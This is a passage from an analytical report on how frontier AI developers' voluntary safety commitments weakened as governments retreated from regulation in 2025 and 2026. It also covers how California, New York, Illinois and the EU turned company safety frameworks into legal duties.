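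All of these forces depend on somebody noticing a broken promise. A customer can tell when a model is slow or unreliable, but not when its developer has shortened a test for biological weapons. King and Lenox warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless members look alike. Liability is also a weaker deterrent for catastrophic risks, because a court cannot collect more than a company owns. A developer that might cause damage worth ten times its value will ignore most of that damage if it considers only what it could lose. Mutual restraint also weakens if developers believe they are near the end of a race, because they then have little to fear from a rival's later retaliation.

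Early regulation may also be bad regulation. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it conceded that tests for dangerous capabilities were fundamentally difficult, and a statute passed that autumn might have fixed those tests in place for years. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses a model of a technology race to show that punishing all risk-taking can leave society worse off. It proposes instead that developers choose whether to make a binding safety promise, and that only those that break one face sanctions. This result counts against blanket rules, but it does not support unenforced promises, because the scheme needs peers or an institution to punish breaches. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) likewise finds, in an economic model, that moderate safety requirements raise investment in safety, while overly strict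 ones might drive the provider of the underlying model out of the market.

The best-supported objection is that penalties discourage candour. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a policy of reducing fines for companies that audit themselves and report what they find. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), a company must correct the violation within 60 days, and it gets no relief for repeated violations or for those that may cause serious harm. The policy is only a guideline, so a company that qualifies has no enforceable right to the reduction. The study suggests that companies did not report significant violations because the terms were unfavourable to them.

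AI developers may feel this temptation more strongly, because they often know things about their models that no outsider could discover. A developer that expects to be punished for possessing a dangerous model has a reason to test less thoroughly. Developers also have a reason to publish vaguer commitments if they expect a regulator to enforce them. A stronger threat of regulation could therefore lead companies to keep their promises more faithfully but promise less.

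### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the penalty for breaking a promise is 10 and the chance of incurring it has fallen to 0.1. The expected penalty is then 1, which is still enough to deter a company from breaking any promise if it would gain less than 1 by doing so. If the threat of regulation matters, then when governments retreat, companies should first drop the promises they would gain most by breaking, such as those to pause training or delay a release, and keep the others.

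The rival explanation is that competition and the rising cost of safeguards alone led developers to weaken their commitments. These pressures can produce much the same behaviour as a retreat from regulation. At *p* = 0.4, both developers kept their promises. If the safeguard then becomes more expensive by 3, perhaps because more capable models need security that can withstand attacks by a state, a developer that keeps its promise earns 7 if its rival does the same and 2 if it does not, compared with 9 and 3 for dropping the safeguard. Both developers therefore drop it, even though no government has retreated from regulation.

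| If regulatory threat matters | If competition and costs act alone |
|---|---|
| Costly promises weaken first, soon after the prospect of law fades | Costly promises weaken first, but when rivals catch up or an expensive safeguard falls due, whatever governments are doing |
| Escape clauses spread, because companies no longer expect a law to bind their rivals | Escape clauses spread, beginning with the companies under the most competitive pressure |
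| Disclosure replaces restraint: companies publish more about risks and promise less about what they will hold back | Disclosure shrinks too, since reports take staff time and may inform rivals |
| Promises written into law survive, while the same companies drop promises of similar cost that no law covers | Legal backing makes little difference, and companies neglect duties and promises of similar cost alike |

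The first two predictions distinguish the explanations only by timing, so they are a weak test if governments retreat just as competition intensifies. Promises written into law provide a better test, because the same company faces the same rivals and costs whether or not a particular promise has legal force. Also, if companies add costly promises when governments turn back toward regulation, while competition is as fierce as before, rising costs cannot be the whole explanation.

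Companies may also let safeguards lapse without weighing whether doing so is in their interest. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations under pressure to produce come to treat small departures from their own safety rules as normal, because each one passes without disaster. It traces this drift in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island accident and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing and the operators of Three Mile Island both had a federal regulator at the time. Drift of this kind would show up more in missed deadlines, shortened tests and exceptions the company thought too minor to publish than in announced policy revisions.

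## Governments repeal, delay and narrow AI safety rules, 2025 to mid-2026

In the eighteen months after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, governments in Europe and North America delayed or narrowed other AI rules and let several planned ones lapse. Only the revocation ended a safety duty that frontier developers already had. Most of the other decisions postponed rules for other kinds of AI or made future rules less likely.

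| Form of retreat | Main cases | Effect on frontier developers' safety duties |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | US Executive Order 14110, January 2025 | Ended the duty to report training plans, weight security and red-team results to the government |
| Changed mandate | The British and American AI Safety Institutes, February and June 2025 | None, because both institutes tested models by agreement |
| Abandoned or postponed plan | Canada's AI bill, the EU's AI Liability Directive, Britain's frontier AI bill | No existing duty lost, but the British bill would have created some |
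| Delay | EU rules for "high-risk" AI systems, July 2026 | None for general-purpose models |
| Narrowing | Exemptions and lighter paperwork in the same EU law | None for general-purpose models |

### The American repeal

The Commerce Department had only begun to enforce the reporting duty when Trump ended it. According to Covington & Burling, a law firm, the department had already sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developers of powerful models. In September 2024 it proposed making the reports quarterly, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies would have had to disclose any plans for the next six months involving a computing cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second or a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about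 12 days. The government would therefore have learned of nearly every machine that could train a frontier model quickly, as well as the models themselves.

The department had not finalized that rule by January 2025. Developers no longer had to answer government surveys, and they no longer faced the prospect of a permanent reporting system.

Three days after the repeal, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials were to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy. Until those changes could be made, agencies were to grant every exemption the law allowed. The order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and placed no new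 duty on developers.

In the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration objected that Biden's AI order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The order required little of developers beyond reports, so much of its influence on them came from the regulation that might follow, which the administration was now promising not to introduce. In December 2025 Trump went further, calling Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order aimed mainly at overriding state AI laws.

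### New mandates for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States had founded AI Safety Institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The institutes tested models that developers chose to share, and neither could block a release.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had always been voluntary. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for capabilities that might threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would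 also assess foreign AI systems, look for back doors in adversaries' systems, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That is a fair reading for tests related to weapons and hacking. It is less clear whether the center will address the risk that a model might evade human control, which Biden's order expressly named and which is hard to demonstrate in advance. The new mandate neither mentions nor excludes such work. Few developers would expect an agency charged with resisting regulation abroad to make its own voluntary standards binding.

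Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. The new remit still covered most of the dangers that frontier safety frameworks address.

### Paris and the laws that did not arrive

Governments had planned to develop proposals on severe AI risks for the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's closing statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, set no thresholds for severe risk, so companies remained free to choose their own.

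The United States and Britain declined to sign even that statement, while China and India signed it. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The British government objected instead that the statement was vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The refusals were not both votes against safety rules, but developers could see in February 2025 that the two governments that had done the most to obtain voluntary safety commitments from them were no longer leading a joint effort to build on those commitments.

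Britain's Labour government, elected in July 2024, had promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, and its technology secretary had said the law would make their voluntary testing agreements legally binding. No other abandoned or postponed plan of the period came so close to turning the companies' promises of 2023 and 2024 directly into law. In June 2025 it emerged that ministers were delaying the bill to prepare a more comprehensive one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), an article by a law professor who opposes the retreat from regulation, attributes the delay to a fear that overly prescriptive rules would scare off investment, and treats that fear as legitimate.

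Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, during a crisis over the prime minister's leadership. The bill lapsed more because the parliamentary session ended than because of any decision about AI, and this happened two weeks before Trump took office.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* dates the withdrawal to February 2026. Liability, unlike an industry-wide law, falls on the particular company that causes harm. The loss was limited because consumers could already bring claims against AI companies under existing law, as supporters of the withdrawal pointed out, according to *EU Loosens AI Regulations*.

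### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's largest retreat from AI regulation became law in July 2026. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital rules. Parliament and the member governments reached a deal in early May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*), and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The law was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the main rules on high-risk systems would have begun to apply.

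In the AI Act, "high-risk" systems are those used for purposes such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and those that serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. The rules for these systems mainly protect people from discrimination, faulty decisions and unsafe products. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models cover the risks that frontier safety frameworks address.

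The Commission had first proposed a flexible delay. The high-risk rules would apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that technical standards or guidance were ready, or by a final deadline if they never were, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Parliament wanted fixed dates for predictability and backed them in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. The final law made the Commission's final deadlines the fixed start dates.

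| High-risk systems | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards or guidance are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards or guidance are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

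For some systems, the delay could amount to a permanent exemption. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a type of high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling the same design indefinitely without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

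The same law narrowed some duties. It moved AI in machinery from direct regulation under the Act to the EU's machinery law, and allowed medium-sized firms to file simpler documents. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

The Omnibus also added a ban that applies to frontier developers. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. General-purpose products are covered if they can foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Agence Europe links the ban to a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot.

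The EU also strengthened the AI Office, its regulator for general-purpose models. The office now directly supervises most AI systems whose developer also makes the underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If a company under investigation offers commitments to comply with the Act, the office can make them binding and fine the company for breaking them. It cannot do this with any other commitments, but nobody had even this power over the White House or Seoul commitments.

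The Omnibus kept the systemic-risk duties for the largest models and changed only one procedure, removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice formal legal approval. The duties had applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as originally planned, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The chance of a penalty for neglecting frontier safety in Europe therefore rose within a week of the Omnibus, which commentators treated as the EU's retreat.

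Comparisons between countries can miss this distinction. AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable*, a commentary from March 2026, finds that the United States, the EU and Britain had all retreated from AI regulation over the previous year. Its British example is the government's decision to drop a plan that would have let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Only 3% of respondents to the government's online survey supported the plan. Dropping it meant declining to loosen the law, so the example doesn't show a retreat from regulation. The decision also had no bearing on whether a developer would test a model for dangerous capabilities.

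### The case for retreat

European leaders mostly justified the changes as a way to promote economic growth. Reports in 2024 by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, had warned that Europe was falling behind, partly because of fragmented markets and burdensome rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of digital policy, said that attracting investment in AI required a "faster and simpler" environment. Critics accused Virkkunen of giving in to the Trump administration, which she denied. American pressure may have affected the details, but it cannot explain the policy's origin. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), European leaders had called for action on the two reports in October 2024 and for a "simplification revolution" on 8 November, more than two months before Trump took office.

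Businesses complained for years about the cost of compliance. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* mentions a letter from executives at 163 companies in 2023 and another from 110 companies in 2025 that asked for a postponement because the rules were "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex". The Commission's strongest argument for a delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for compliance, and some member states had not set up the authorities to oversee compliance. Companies required to comply in August 2026 might have had to guess at the requirements and then redo the work.

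American officials talked mainly about China. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, complained that Biden had "hamstrung" American companies with his order without asking whether China would do the same to its own.

The developers also made this argument. In submissions to the White House in March 2025, which Abiri quotes, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and proposed a "voluntary partnership" between the federal government and industry. Google wrote that policymakers had paid too much attention to the risks of AI. Anthropic also endorsed the goal of American dominance, but asked for federal agencies able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. Some companies were therefore asking the government to regulate less, even though their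 promises were supposed to last until regulation arrived. This makes it harder to treat the retreat as an independent cause of what they did next.

These arguments support some decisions better than others. The lack of standards is a good reason to delay detailed requirements for hiring software, but it does not justify ceasing to ask a few very rich companies for the results of tests they had already promised to run. Concern for small firms is also a weak argument against a reporting duty aimed mainly at developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters.

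### Abiri's reply

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the American argument that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Abiri argues that this is true only if a country can turn a burst of speed into a lasting lead, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and getting ahead makes the country safer on balance.

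Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of different models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. These gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Methods spread through published research, openly released models and researchers who change jobs. The cost of running a model of a given quality also fell 280-fold in about two years.

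The benchmark figures probably overstate the convergence, because scores bunch together as the best models approach the maximum on a test. A supporter of the retreat could also argue that the lasting lead is in computing capacity, which determines how many copies of a model a country can run, however similar the models are. A short lead is also easy to lose. If American developers are six months ahead, a rule that delays them by three months halves their lead, whereas it would hardly matter if they were five years ahead. Abiri's evidence shows that a country is unlikely to win first and regulate at leisure afterwards, but not that a lead of a few months is worthless. Abiri accepts that sacrificing regulation might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

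Abiri relies largely on evidence from other industries to assess whether regulation slows innovation. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tended to encourage innovation. The median time for the US Food and Drug Administration to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Financial firms that entered a British "regulatory sandbox", where they could test products under supervision, received authorisation 40% faster than usual. But the last two examples compare better regulation with worse, and nobody proposed replacing Biden's reporting duty with a more efficient one. Abiri also offers an investor survey as early evidence on AI, but the survey concerns digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

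Evidence from China supports both sides. Abiri points out that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, so American developers are not racing against unregulated rivals. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. That answers Sacks's complaint that China would not restrain its own companies, but six months is also a long delay in a race where, by Abiri's account, leads last for months. Abiri acknowledges that bad regulation is expensive, citing estimates that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms cost American banks more than $50 billion a year.

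How much regulation slows developers therefore depends on the rule. A licensing system might slow them considerably, but opponents of the reporting duty that Trump repealed have not shown that it delayed any model. Abiri has the stronger argument about that duty, which was the federal rule that mattered most to frontier developers.

The third premise, that getting ahead makes a country safer, is the hardest to settle. Abiri argues that a race without safeguards would bring more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. The opposing case draws on an old idea in international relations, that an overwhelmingly strong country can deter its enemies without fighting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of this argument to the Senate in 2023, when he said that a pause in American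 development would only hand power to adversaries.

How much China's actions matter depends largely on which danger a rule addresses. If the worry is that a terrorist will use an American model to make a weapon, safeguards on American models help whatever China does, though they help less if an equally capable foreign model is freely available. American safeguards do nothing to prevent China from gaining a military advantage, and may make it more likely. When that is the worry, governments face the same collective action problem as competing developers, and Abiri's title describes the result when each chooses speed. The argument applies less to the EU, which cited unfinished standards and economic growth to justify its delay and never claimed that weaker rules would make Europe more secure.

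The Trump administration later moved somewhat closer to Abiri's view of the third premise. In June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, Trump signed an order that CIO Dive called a "striking about-face" on AI security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked, although the new oversight of frontier models was voluntary.

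## State and EU rules that turned company promises into legal duties

While the federal government was ending its only reporting duty for frontier developers, California, New York, Illinois and the EU were making parts of the developers' voluntary commitments legally binding. Most of these rules let each company decide how safe a model must be, but require it to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework may therefore be breaking the law.

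### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set some of the standards itself. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and would have barred developers from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before training began, developers would have needed a way to carry out a full shutdown, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals, says the bill would also have placed duties on auditors and on operators of computing clusters, who would have had to check who their customers were. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, resisted the bill, according to Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile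 AI Bill*.

In his veto message for SB 1047, quoted by The Hill, Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and emphasized transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

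SB 53 kept the narrow scope that Newsom had criticized in the bill he vetoed. It too covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed". Newsom accepted SB 53 once its duties were lighter, which suggests that the burden on developers had mattered to him at least as much as the scope.

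California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers*, 2025). Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

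CSIS found that the most demanding proposals failed, while those closer to what companies already did became law.

| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Independent evaluation | Required | Developer must disclose whether it used any | Developer must disclose whether it used any | Required | Required, with exceptions |
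| Ability to shut a model down fully | Required | No | No | No | No |
| Duties for computing providers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, mainly through a separate EU directive |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

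Legislators found independent evaluation the hardest measure to settle. California legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's original bill included it, but the legislature took it out after fierce opposition.

CSIS attributes the similarities among the surviving rules more to shared authorship than to European influence. The same few companies, academics and campaign groups advised legislators on both sides of the Atlantic. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Anthropic published its own model transparency law in 2025, while legislators were debating the state bills. Developers therefore helped write the duties that now bind them. A law that copies current practice changes little at first, and its value depends on whether it keeps a company to that practice when the company later wants to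 stop.

### How a company's own words become enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a framework, according to the official digest on CalMatters. The statute also requires the developer to comply with it. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, but the company decides what to promise on each. The subjects include the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer will apply, how it protects model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally.

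A developer's framework might state that it will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons and will not release one until outside experts have failed to break its safeguards. In 2024, a developer that skipped the outside experts would have faced criticism and perhaps a complaint that it had deceived its customers. Since January 2026, skipping them has violated California law. The state's attorney general can sue and only has to show that the company did not do what its framework promised, not that the model was dangerous or hurt anybody. The evidence can come from employees with legal protection or from the company's own reports.

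A developer can still change its framework without anyone's approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore lets a company withdraw a promise openly but not quietly ignore it.

This kind of penalty falls only on the company that breaks its word, so it is better suited to protecting promises than the threat of a statute covering the whole industry. Its weakness is that the fines are small, with a limit of $1 million per violation, according to the bill summary on BillTrack50. A company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest the main duties cover, takes in about $1.4 million a day. If delaying a release would cost it a week's sales, a fine alone gives it little reason to wait. The company may worry more about the attorney general's investigation and the publicity of a court finding that it broke a safety law.

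The law can also give developers a reason to promise less. If one company promises to test its models every three months, another promises to test them "regularly", and both go four months between tests, only the first is in breach. SB 53 requires developers to address every listed subject, but it sets no minimum for how demanding their commitments must be. A developer's lawyer would have good reason to replace "will" with "aims to" throughout the company's promises.

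### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic found another way to limit what the law could enforce. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included the promise to pause, as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law or differ from it.

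There is a reasonable case for keeping legal duties and voluntary promises in separate documents. A company that can be taken to court over every sentence will write cautiously, and a separate voluntary document lets it set goals that it may not reach. Readers can also see which practices the company regards as legal obligations. But the company then decides which of its promises the state can enforce, and it has a strong incentive to leave the most expensive ones in the voluntary document. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from a policy that it had already separated from its legal duties.

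SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could therefore still be in breach, but truthfully announcing that it was abandoning the policy would not break this rule.

### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Five days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that risk level.

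OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal unsupervised for an extended period. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. *They Asked for Regulation. Here's How It's Going*, an unsigned Controlplane Labs blog post, calls this kind of accountability "a suggestion with a filing fee" in its account of the dispute.

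That judgment is premature because a watchdog's accusation does not establish a violation. If high cybersecurity risk alone triggered the safeguards, OpenAI broke its framework. If the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the company complied, provided it had assessed the model's autonomy correctly. OpenAI had the final say on the framework's meaning while it was voluntary, but under SB 53 a court could decide, though only if the attorney general brought a case. The dispute also shows how vague drafting can help a developer, since OpenAI's defence depended on wording it admitted was unclear.

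### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, after dropping the independent audits and whistleblower protections in the original bill. The version it passed prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments brought it close to SB 53. They removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million and added loss of control to the risks the act covers.

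Like SB 53, New York's amended act makes a developer's framework enforceable by requiring the developer to follow what it publishes. Developers face the same temptation as under SB 53 to write their frameworks vaguely. The act's duties begin on 1 January 2027. New York will have a dedicated office in its financial regulator to oversee developers, which California lacks, and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than California's. The act has no whistleblower protection, so the state may find it harder to learn that a company has departed from its framework.

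California and New York require developers to disclose and follow their own plans, though both states could have required them to hold back dangerous models. Developers promised at Seoul in 2024 to hold back such models, but in these two states that promise is legally binding only on a developer that includes it in its compliance framework.

Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the first law in the country to require annual independent safety audits of frontier laboratories, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), an essay by a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts. Under SB 53, an attorney general cannot easily check whether a company follows its framework without seeing inside the company, and audits address that problem. They help less with vague promises, because an auditor can confirm that a developer tested its models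 "regularly" without finding that it tested them often enough.

It is uncertain how many companies these laws cover. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). CSIS infers from this that California's main duties would apply in practice only to xAI and OpenAI. The true number of companies is probably higher, because developers seldom disclose how much computing power they use, and Anthropic published a compliance framework although none of its models was on the list. About 15 more models fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, which brings them under the EU's rules for systemic risk.

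### The EU's code of practice

The EU attaches legal consequences to company frameworks less directly. The AI Act describes its duties for the most capable general-purpose models only broadly, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies the details.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It still had to comply with the Act.

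Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework, gives it to the AI Office and implements it. The framework must define risk levels and explain how the company will judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. Before putting a model on the market, the company gives the office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. If the company finds the risks unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced them. Of these rules, this one comes closest to turning a pause commitment into law, although each company still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

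A signatory might promise in its framework to apply stronger safeguards to models past a certain capability threshold, then release such a model without them. The company could then no longer rely on the code to show that it has reduced systemic risk as the Act requires, so the AI Office could investigate it for breaking the Act. The office can demand documents, test the model and require the company to reduce the model's risks, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The code itself carries no fine, but fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

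Companies have less incentive to promise little under the EU code than under California's law, because a regulator reads each company's framework and can object that it is inadequate. California's law mostly requires companies to follow the framework they wrote. The code is also stricter on outside testing. Signatories must use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified experts. Companies complained that this exceeded the Act's requirements, while Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The exceptions could weaken the rule considerably, since few experts can test for the most dangerous capabilities.

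The code also covers harms that the American laws leave out, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and harms than any American state law.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's duties for new models since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office can begin an inquiry by requesting information and does not have to publish the request, so its early enforcement may be hard for outsiders to see.

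### The attempt to override the states

American developers had reason to doubt that the state laws would last. Congress can override state laws on a subject by passing a federal law, which is called preemption. Republican leaders tried to do this before SB 53 passed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban.

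The White House tried again that autumn, also without success. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025), Sacks and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, led an effort to put preemption into the annual defence bill, and its targets included the rules emerging in New York and California.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, the lawyer who heads the privacy group EPIC, as saying that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

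The order influenced some states anyway. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), Virginia's legislators held back on AI bills in 2026 partly because they feared losing broadband money, even though the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for naming the laws it considered onerous. Colorado replaced its 2024 law on high-risk AI with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. But neither case involved a frontier safety law. California and New York kept theirs, and Illinois approved its audit requirement several months after Trump signed the order.

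On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It would bar states from regulating AI development, which the administration called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update. States could still enforce general laws protecting children. The framework also opposed a new federal agency to regulate AI. Had Congress adopted it as written, preemption would have removed the duties that states impose on frontier developers and put little in their place.

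### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan proposed a bipartisan draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

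In return, the federal government would have required large developers to publish frameworks much like those under SB 53. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft also provided for audits of the largest laboratories twice a year. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, so a developer that neglected a safeguard for 30 days could have been fined up to $30 million, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53 if a court treated the lapse as a single violation. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules. This form of preemption could therefore have regulated frontier developers more strictly than California does.

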